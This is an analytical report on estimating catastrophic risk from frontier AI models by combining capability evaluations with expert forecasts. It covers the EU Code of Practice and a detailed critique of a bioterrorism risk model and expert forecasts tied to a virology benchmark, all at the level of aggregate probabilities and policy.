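# Estimating catastrophic risk from frontier AI models by combining evaluations with forecasts

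## What evaluations measure, what forecasts add, and how a risk estimate is built from them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers, governments and outside researchers want to know how likely such a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, usually meaning a deliberately started epidemic, an enormously damaging cyber attack, or automated AI research that escapes human control. Insurers can price fire cover using decades of data on house fires, but no comparable record exists for these harms, so researchers have begun to build estimates from capability evaluations and forecasts. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do under stated conditions. A forecast gives the probability of something nobody has observed yet, such as an ability that next year's models may have or an epidemic in the coming decade.

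### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models and compare them. Benchmarks are cheap to run because a computer can usually do the marking. Developers use them largely for comparison, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that its developer judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new model is no more dangerous. This inference holds only while benchmark scores track broader ability and still distinguish between models. When the best models all score too high for a benchmark to separate them, it is saturated, and testers need harder tasks. A model trained to decline dangerous questions will also score low, even if it knows the answers, so testers have to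 distinguish refusal from inability.

A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it, a difference called uplift. Researchers give two groups the same task, but only one group the model, and compare their success rates. These studies take much longer than a benchmark run, and small ones are hard to interpret. In a hypothetical study, 10 of 100 novices succeed unaided and 15 of 100 succeed with the model. The measured uplift is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14 points, so the model might not help at all, or it might more than double the success rate.

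In a simulated threat scenario, evaluators stage a safe imitation of a long stretch of the path to harm and count how often participants reach the end. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with a narrower test for a "bottleneck", a single skill that specialists believe a would-be attacker lacks and needs to succeed. If the model cannot supply that skill, the developer concludes that the obstacle remains. That conclusion is reasonable if the specialists picked the right obstacle, an assumption that a simulation does not require. The categories overlap in practice, and a simulation that evaluators run with and without the model is also an uplift study.

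Developers tend to start with benchmarks and run costly human studies only if cheaper tests don't settle the matter. Every result depends on capability elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, training, compute) that testers put into getting the model's best performance. Someone may later get better performance from the same model, so a test usually gives a lower bound on its capability.

### Kinds of forecast

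Trend extrapolation projects a quantity forward from its past record. One example shaped European policy. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers, assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would face the duties for such models. In a statement alongside the text, they warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds would pass it within a few years. Extrapolation is good for estimating how many models will pass a threshold, but it does not show what harm any of them could do.

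When a quantity has no historical record, researchers turn to expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a version called the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each specialist makes a private estimate, discusses the others' reasoning with them, and then revises in private, after which the organisers combine the results. Specialists give a most likely value and an interval around it, so that the final estimate reflects their uncertainty. The nuclear power industry has long used elicitation for failures too rare to count. In AI, few people know both the models and other relevant subjects, such as the habits of criminal hackers. Murray and colleagues cite this shortage as their reason for trying language models as additional estimators,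 after checking them against human experts.

Members of a superforecaster panel qualify differently, through a record of highly accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Much of their skill is calibration, which means that their stated probabilities match how often events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them happen. But this record comes from questions that resolved, and catastrophes are too rare to score forecasters on in the same way.

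Any of these groups can also give a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event given that something else has happened. An organiser might ask how likely a large epidemic is by a certain year if AI models match specialists on a certain test by then, and how likely it is if they do not. The gap between the two answers is only a rough measure of how much the capability matters, because a world in which models match specialists early may also differ in other ways, such as having cheaper biotechnology or faster progress in general. Forecasters may have those differences in mind when they answer.

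### Why neither is enough alone

A test score is not a probability of harm. Murray and colleagues object that developers measure capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, and leave out who would attack, what they would target and how the harm would come about. A model could answer nearly every question on a hard biology benchmark and still add little risk if the people who want to cause an epidemic are stuck at a step that doesn't depend on knowledge. If a model helps with the step where they are stuck, it could add considerable risk even with a modest score.

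A forecast of harm with no evidence about capability doesn't show why forecasters disagree. Suppose one panellist puts the yearly chance of some AI-enabled attack at 5% and another at 0.1%. They may disagree about what the models can do, or about how many people would want to use them that way. Splitting the estimate into parts shows where they disagree, and some of the parts can be tested.

Murray and colleagues point out that data on harm from AI systems are scarce, with biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, and it comes from years when the models in question did not exist. If a type of attack has not occurred in twenty years, and its chance is the same and independent each year, the record is still compatible at the 95% level with an annual chance of up to about 14%.

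### The identity and its three joints

Most attempts to combine the two kinds of evidence amount to filling in one equation, whether or not they write it down:

P(harm in a year) = Σ over capability levels [ P(harm | capability, safeguards) × P(capability | test results, date) ]

The vertical bar means "given". We first list the levels of ability that the models might have, for example "can guide a novice through the whole of a dangerous task" and "cannot". For each level, we multiply the probability of harm given that models have that ability by the probability that they have it, then add the results. This is the law of total probability, and it holds as arithmetic as long as the levels do not overlap and cover every possibility. The equation as written also assumes that, once we know the models' capability, test results and the date do not change the probability of harm. If hospitals or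 banks improve their defences over the years, for instance, the date belongs in the harm term as well.

The equation relies on three inferences, and the evidence for each can fail separately. The first is from an evaluation score to what the model can do outside the test. It depends on how well the evaluation elicited the model's capabilities, whether the test is saturated, and how realistic the tasks are. The second is from capability to harm, which depends on the number and competence of attackers, the model's safeguards and the target's defences. Evaluations contribute little to this inference, and most of the numbers come from expert elicitation. The third is from today to a later date. Decision-makers rarely care only about the model that was tested, since models improve after testing and other developers catch up.

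Many steps separate a capability from a harm, so researchers usually build a risk model, a chain of events from one to the other with a number on each link. Murray and colleagues use four factors: the number of people or groups who attempt the attack, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt completes all the necessary steps, and the damage if it does. They first estimate these factors without AI to get the baseline risk, which is the estimated probability or cost of a harm without the AI capability. They then ask experts how the factors would change for an AI model with a given score on a risk indicator, which is something measurable, such as a benchmark result, used to set a number in the risk model. Multiplying all four factors gives the expected loss per year. Multiplying only the first three gives the yearly rate of successful attacks, which can be converted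 to a yearly probability.

Murray and colleagues also quote a shorter formula from Wisakanto and colleagues, who multiply the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. This formula covers only the branch of the identity in which the capability is real. It omits the harm that would occur if the capability were absent, so a decision-maker cannot use it alone to estimate how much risk the AI model has added.

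### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Let the harm be an attack above some fixed size, and let there be only two capability levels. If the capability is real, the chance of such an attack is 2% a year. If it is not, the chance is 0.2% a year, which is the baseline. A test has made it 60% likely that the capability is real. Then

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 0.2% = 1.20% + 0.08% = 1.28% a year.

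Of that 1.28%, the baseline accounts for 0.2 points, since the world would have faced it anyway. The model adds the other 1.08.

The 60% comes from updating an earlier estimate on a test result. In this example, the developer thought the capability 30% likely before the test. A model with the capability passes the test 70% of the time, and a model without it passes 20% of the time, perhaps by pattern-matching to published answers. When the model passes, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 60%. Had the model failed, the probability would have dropped to about 14% and the risk estimate to about 0.45%, still more than twice the baseline. If the benchmark saturates, so that models with and without the capability pass equally often, a pass leaves the probability at 30% and the risk estimate at 0.74%.

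The 2% comes from a risk model. Ten groups, each making an attempt every other year, with a 0.4% chance of success per attempt, give 10 × 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or a probability of about 2%. The estimate responds very differently to its three inputs:

| Change | Capability is real | Harm if real | Harm if not | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 60% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.28% |
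| Stronger test evidence | 90% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.82% |
| Weaker test evidence | 30% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.74% |
| Baseline twice as high | 60% | 2% | 0.4% | 1.36% |
| Safeguards cut harm to a quarter | 60% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.38% |
| Harm if real twice as high | 60% | 4% | 0.2% | 2.48% |
| Harm if real ten times as high | 60% | 20% | 0.2% | 12.08% |

However clear the test result, it can only move the estimate between 0.2% and 2%. Errors about what happens once the capability exists have no such bounds, and it is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten when the inputs are the number of people who would attempt an attack and their chance of success. The estimate is therefore more sensitive to the input with the weakest evidence than to the one with the strongest. This pattern depends on the numbers, and it might not hold in a case with well-documented attackers and a poor test.

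The risk estimate also depends on how the analyst handles uncertainty. If three equally credible specialists put the harm at 0.2%, 2% and 20% a year, assuming the capability is real, their median gives the same 1.28% as before, while their mean of 7.4% gives 4.52%. Both are defensible summaries of the same panel. Murray and colleagues avoid reducing the experts' views to one number too early by using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and reports the whole spread of results. If readers see only one number from the simulation, they still need to know whether it is a mean or a median.

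The risk estimate changes over time as the probability of capability changes. If that probability is 60% this year and forecasters expect it to be 90% next year, the yearly risk rises from 1.28% to 1.82%, even though the tested model has not changed. The chance of at least one attack over the two years is about 3.1%.

### Who wants the number

Developers already make decisions of this kind, mostly without such a number. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. When *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) appeared, three frontier companies had published policies based on them. Less than a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's survey listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Capability thresholds are the most common approach in such frameworks, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold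 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues for going further in its 2024 paper, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Its summary of the paper describes a risk threshold as a direct statement of the highest level of expected or probable harm that is acceptable. Its example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. In the invented case above, the figure to compare with such a limit is the increase of 1.08 percentage points, not the total of 1.28%.

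The Centre argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. People care about a model's laboratory knowledge only because of the epidemics and losses that might follow from it. Whoever sets a capability threshold makes an implicit judgement about harm, and the threshold does not adjust when the world changes. A risk threshold makes that judgement explicit. It also allows comparison with other dangerous technologies. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

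The Centre itself cautions, however, that risk is harder to evaluate reliably than capability. Suppose the developer in the worked example will accept a total risk of at most 1% a year. The estimate of 1.28% would then rule out release. If a second team reads the same test in the same way but puts the harm at 1% instead of 2%, its estimate is 0.68%, which would permit release. Neither team could settle the dispute by measuring anything in the model, and a developer who wants to ship has an obvious motive to prefer the second team. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. It recommends beginning with a small number of defined scenarios, because a risk model that covers every path to harm is extremely difficult to build.

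The Centre therefore recommends a compromise for now, in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Companies could use the identity to get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. With a limit of 1% a year and the harm figures as first given, the developer can tolerate a probability of up to about 44% that the capability is real, and can design its tests and alarms around that figure. This still relies on the weak number, but people debate it once, in advance, rather than just before a launch. The Centre adds that regulators are the most legitimate judges of how much risk is too much, and that risk estimates should arguably inform decisions more directly if they become more reliable.

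### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly adopts this approach. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models carry systemic risk, and the commitments in it match the three joints fairly closely.

Signatories will run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. The Code's example methods include benchmarks, human uplift studies and simulations. To get from capability to harm, signatories will build risk scenarios, model the risk, and then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". This comes close to requiring the left-hand side of the identity, but the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the listed examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can therefore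 follow the Code without producing a percentage.

Forecasting general trends, such as those in computing power or algorithmic efficiency, is one of several suggested ways to gather background information. Each signatory must also divide a risk into measurable tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts made with other companies, but the signatory must give its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, included a section for these timelines in a template it published to help companies write their frameworks.

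The tiers are based on capabilities, and risk estimates are optional, so the forecast the Code requires is of capability. It supplies the date in the identity but not the harm. The Code also sets no maximum acceptable risk. Signatories set and justify their own criteria for what is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if it meets them with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation in the tests, improvement in the model after the assessment, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Signatories can account for that accuracy only if someone has compared earlier estimates with what happened afterwards.

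Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report contains the signatory's risk estimates, its evaluation results, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and the conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. Risk assessment continues after release. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that data on how people actually use a model can inform the assessment, as Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported. Such data could eventually make estimates of how capability leads to harm more reliable, at least for harms that leave traces in ordinary use.

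The Code is voluntary, and by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The underlying duties, in Article 55 of the AI Act, bind providers of systemic-risk models whether or not they sign the Code. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are a separate part of the Act. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, evaluate models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

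The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets them as a sign that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to meet its three chapters in another way. Arab 48 reported that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. A request does not in itself imply a breach. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

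A company that meets a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission instead points companies to the Code, which does not give them that presumption. For now, no official standard defines how good an estimate of probability and severity has to be, so the AI Office has to judge each estimate on its merits.

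## A model that turns a biology evaluation into expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much a worrying biology evaluation should raise the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers only lone attackers, defined as one to five people whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. He chose them partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes anthrax, state programmes and well-funded groups.

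The model accounts for AI through two hypothetical test results. In the first, a randomised trial, STEM graduates (people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) try for three months to produce a virus as complex as influenza. Their success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the latest AI models than with the internet and the models of 2023. In the second, judges chosen by the American national security community rate attack plans that graduates wrote with AI help, and on average find them satisfactory. Righetti asks what would follow if both results occurred and nobody added safeguards.

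His model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness to try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, STEM graduates and everyone else with enough money to try.

### Along the chain

The number of people is the best-supported estimate, because governments count degrees. Righetti starts from American statistics, adds up graduates from past years, discounting for outdated skills, removes those who could not afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. He estimates about 150,000 PhDs, 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

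Righetti's estimates of laboratory success rest mainly on expert judgement. He knew of no public study of how well novices do at such work, and the specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success and novices 0–5%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts, who gave PhDs a lower chance. Their median answers imply about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates. As a check, Righetti also used error rates from surgery, glider flying and other skilled work. He settled on 20% for PhDs, 1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These figures allow for people giving up. Using past terrorist plots, survey answers and data on gym membership, he estimates that 32% of those who put in one month's effort would last three months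 and 8% would last a year.

Someone who succeeds in the laboratory may still fail to carry out an attack. For this link, Righetti mostly uses reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events whose frequency stands in for the one he wants. They include terrorist plots with unconventional weapons, attempts on American presidents and large robberies. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one. He adjusts such figures upwards, since anyone who has got this far is probably unusually capable, and uses 65% for PhDs and 26% for the others. (His summary tables label this row as the share "caught or stopped", but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

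Someone counts as willing to try if they would put in at least a month of effort in a given year. Righetti estimates how many people are willing from a few past cases, reference classes of other violence, and his own judgement of how the two compare. His estimates are 0.3 per million PhDs, 0.03 per million STEM graduates and 0.01 per million others. For PhDs and STEM graduates, the 90% range runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it.

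A working virus does not necessarily cause an epidemic. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes building a viable organism from producing one with hazardous properties. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a release would cause an epidemic, with a range of 10–40%. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts and gives little weight to the survey answers because they split into two groups.

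He can estimate deaths per epidemic from history, but only from natural epidemics. He draws on three published studies of past outbreaks for his average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply averages between 1 and 4.5 million, but these fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

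The table gives his central inputs. Where a cell has two figures, the second applies once AI has passed both tests. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
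| Attacks per year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

Adding up the last row gives 0.0077 attacks a year before AI and 0.0564 after. If each attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.13%. Righetti's own Monte Carlo simulation gives 0.15% and 1.05%.

### Three versions of the headline

The summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* on GovAI's website gives lower figures. The probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, "equivalent to approximately 10,000 expected deaths per year, or $120B in damages". It is unclear whether the 10,000 deaths are the increase or the new total. The implied toll per epidemic is 2 million deaths if they are the increase (10,000 divided by 0.5%), or about 1.7 million if they are the total. The damages work out to $12 million per death, more than the $8.75 million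 that Righetti uses in the full report.

In the full report, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the abstract describes the difference of 12,000 as "additional". At $8.75 million per death, that comes to $105 billion, which the report rounds to $100 billion. The conclusion attributes all 14,000 deaths to the increase in risk, which slightly overstates its effect. The 12,000 is an average over all years, and about 99 in 100 would have no such epidemic even after AI has passed both tests.

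A larger problem is that Righetti's central figures for "expected" deaths are medians of the simulation, whereas an expected value is a mean. He describes the 2,000 as a median when he tests single inputs. Dividing 12,000 deaths by the rise of 0.9 percentage points also gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, roughly half of the 2.5 million in his own inputs. A developer would need the mean to weigh harms against benefits, and it is much higher here because a few simulated worlds are far worse than the rest. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies by ten), his published ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year before AI and 58,000 after. On that reading, the additional expected toll is around 50,000 a year, four times the headline figure.

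Righetti also models a third AI capability, helping to identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic. This raises the probability only a little further, to 1.3%, but he assumes much deadlier outbreaks, so expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

### How much of the increase comes from the tests

Only about a third of the rise follows from the trial. If the only number that changes in the table is STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1% to 11%, the yearly probability reaches 0.47%. The rest of the rise comes from other changes that Righetti thinks would accompany such a result. He assumes that AI also doubles the PhDs' success rate, makes the third group twenty times as capable, and doubles the willingness of everyone except the PhDs, since people may be more willing to try something they expect to work. These assumptions are reasonable, but the trial would not measure any of them.

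The second test, the study of attack plans, is a condition for the headline result but doesn't change any of the numbers. Righetti assumes that AI would help people with operations, but that those who now get through the laboratory stage would be less exceptional than before, and that these two effects roughly cancel.

The model may give the trial result too much weight. Participants in the trial would have a financial incentive and would work for up to three months. Righetti estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers who put in a month would continue for three. If the 10-point gain reached only those people, the graduates' success rate would rise by about 3 points, and the yearly probability after AI would be 0.70% instead of 1.13%. But people who kept going for longer might gain more than 10 points, and quick early progress might persuade more of them to continue. The trial would also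 need more people than he proposes. With 100 participants split evenly, success rates of 1% and 11% would mean about one success in one group and five or six in the other, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. He does, however, ask the reader to assume that another group has replicated the finding.

### What the reviewers gave

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft, spent about five hours on their own ranges for each input, and then gave overall estimates, which could differ from what the model implied. Afterwards they saw each other's reasoning and could revise their answers.

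| | Yearly probability, before AI | After AI | Deaths a year, before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

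The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. For the reviewers, each end of the range is the median of their answers. GovAI's web summary gives probabilities closer to the reviewers' than to Righetti's. The experts' row also shows that medians can't simply be combined, since the probability triples while estimated deaths rise by less than half.

Righetti reads the survey as broadly supporting his estimates. The support is modest, because the reviewers had read his numbers and reasons before giving theirs. He acknowledges this as a drawback of giving them more information. The reviewers also disagreed sharply, which the medians don't show. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole 90% range lay outside another's. Typical uncertainty grew over the steps of the model, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

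Some written comments address the assumptions behind the increase. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor." Another considered raising the willingness figures but decided this was too speculative, a point two others also made. If willingness stays the same, the table gives 0.68% a year after AI, close to the reviewers' median.

### Willingness dominates

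The next table starts from the 0.15% baseline and varies one input at a time across Righetti's 90% range, keeping the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs' willingness to try | 0.03–3 per million | 0.05–1.2% |
| Number of PhDs | 40,000–400,000 | 0.07–0.35% |
| PhDs' laboratory success | 5–50% | 0.07–0.33% |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 10–40% | 0.08–0.31% |
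| STEM graduates' laboratory success | 0.1–4% | 0.13–0.25% |

Varying willingness among PhDs changes the estimate by a factor of 25, while no other input in the table changes it by much more than a factor of five. Willingness among PhDs matters so much because they account for about three-quarters of the attacks in the baseline, despite being by far the smallest group. The input that a laboratory trial of graduates could measure precisely changes the estimate by a factor of two.

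With AI help, most of the attacks come from STEM graduates, so the estimate depends most on their willingness to attack. Varying that willingness across its range raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.5% to 7.3%. A probability of 7.3% would be an emergency for any government, while 0.5% is within the range Righetti gives for a world without AI help. Expected deaths also depend on the size of the worst outbreaks, which he names along with the PhDs' willingness as the main sources of uncertainty in the baseline.

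Ability and willingness also multiply, so raising both increases expected deaths by more than the sum of the increases from raising each alone. In Righetti's tests, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 when their willingness rises to one per million. When both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. An evaluation that measures only ability could therefore miss most of the increase in risk from an AI model that also makes such attacks more tempting.

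### The reference-class problem

No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, so the willingness figure has to come from events that resemble one in some respects. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Righetti cites for the sceptical side of the debate, names two of the usual cases: Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and the American anthrax letters of 2001. Neither fits his definition, because Aum Shinrikyo had more than five people working on its weapons and anthrax does not spread from person to person the way influenza does. Excluding such cases would leave almost nothing to count, but including them means judging whether each attacker would have chosen an epidemic had it been feasible.

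Righetti tries several classes, and they disagree widely:

- A database of people who sought biological agents between 1993 and 2024 gives about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year.
- A search for groups that might have chosen an epidemic if they could finds one strong case since 1970, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda. It gives about 0.002 per million, although these are organisations and the model is about individuals.
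- Pilots who deliberately crash airliners give about 0.3 per million pilots a year. Righetti treats this as far too high for epidemics, because such an act takes much less preparation and he thinks the wish to start an epidemic is much rarer.
- A count of people whose beliefs might justify an epidemic, multiplied by how often extremists act on their beliefs, gives about 0.0005 per million.

Righetti also uses plots against American presidents, but the report gives two different rates for them. The main text puts the rate at about 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. The appendix counts 32 plots since the Second World War among about 175 million adults, which is one per 400 million person-years, or about thirty times lower. The main-text figure looks like a mistake. It may have affected his choice of 0.03 for STEM graduates, which is roughly the geometric mean of 0.01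 and 0.1.

The appendix also ends with an overall estimate that a given person has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, with a range from one in 5 billion to one in 50 million. The model's figure for STEM graduates is one in 33 million, which is above that range. If the table used the appendix's estimate for everyone except the PhDs, and still doubled it after AI, the baseline risk would barely change, dropping to 0.12%, but the risk after AI would drop from 1.13% to 0.28%. The rise in risk would then be about a sixth of what it was, and most of it would come from the assumed effect on PhDs, which the trial of graduates would not test.

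One argument for the higher figures is that records of terrorism miss plots that the police never publicised or that the plotters abandoned. For ricin, a plant toxin, there are about 0.3 public incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions is above ten. He also points out that terrorists copy one another, so an old average may be a poor guide to the next decade. Still, the model's rates are high if they apply to everyone in each group, as the reference classes imply. They amount to two or three serious attempts worldwide every year, nearly all by people with no real chance of succeeding.

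A few more years of data won't settle the baseline. Even at Righetti's post-AI figure of 1.05% a year, the world would have a 59% chance of going fifty years without such an epidemic. Experts in a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) identified a similar technical difficulty, since variable biological data and the role of hands-on knowledge make it hard to measure AI's effect or set a credible baseline.

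Righetti replies that decisions about AI models will rest on assumptions like these anyway, and that an explicit model lets people see and dispute them. Readers can put their own figures into an online version. This openness is a good defence of the method, and the recalculations above were possible only because he published his inputs, but it is a weaker defence of the headline figure, which circulates without them. He considers the evidence strongest on the number of potential attackers and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on willingness and on whether a known virus would spread. He expects willingness to be harder to narrow down than the other inputs, although he thinks government agencies, with access to private information on foiled plots, may have better options than outside researchers.

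## Experts' epidemic forecasts conditional on a virology test

Righetti estimated the probability of each step between an AI capability and an epidemic, then multiplied the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, asked a panel about the overall probability directly in a study by Williams and colleagues, which Righetti drew on for his laboratory figures. Panel members estimated the yearly probability of an epidemic, then what it would be if AI models had achieved certain test results. They had to account for the intermediate steps themselves.

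Righetti also co-wrote the FRI study, and in his own report he thanks the institute for help with a forecasting survey. Both projects put the yearly risk somewhat above 1% once AI passes their tests, but because of these ties, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

### The panel and its question

TIME reported in July 2025 that the panel had 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who answered between December 2024 and February 2025. FRI recruited the experts from highly ranked molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 78% had doctorates, and 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The superforecasters were invited because of their results in geopolitical tournaments, so their track records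 are mostly in politics.

FRI asked experts for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then described thirteen scenarios for what AI models might be able to do. In the scenarios it charted, the evaluation result arrives in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves about two years for the capability to affect the world.

The event has to be ten times as deadly as Righetti's, but it can have many more causes, since he counted only deliberate attacks by one to five people. Parry, Williams and colleagues state in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that "human-caused" also covered laboratory accidents in a later FRI survey. If the 2025 panel understood the term the same way, part of its baseline is the risk of accidents, which has little to do with novices and chatbots. Suppose accidents make up half of a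 0.3% baseline and AI does not affect them. A rise in the total to 1.5% would then mean that the risk of deliberate epidemics had risen ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published when the results came out, describes 322 multiple-choice questions that the organisations developed with 57 virologists. Many include images. A typical question describes a problem with a laboratory experiment and asks which factors matter. The virologists took many of the problems from their own work and tried to choose ones that could not be solved with a search engine.

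*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test's results, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists when each comparison used only questions in that person's field.

In FRI's scenario, an AI model does as well as the best of five teams of virologists, which is a higher bar than matching a typical individual. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant to measure how a group of experts performs on the test, on the grounds that a group is a more informative comparison than people working alone. That is sensible, since real laboratories rely on colleagues to spot each other's mistakes.

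A model that matches the top team has only equalled its score on written questions. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's research, calls the test "pretty limited" because it covers only single-turn conversations, in which the model answers once. A real user could ask follow-up questions, so the test may miss some of the help that a model can give. It also leaves out hands-on laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a newer model's results on the test, similarly distinguishes virology knowledge relevant to risk from the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

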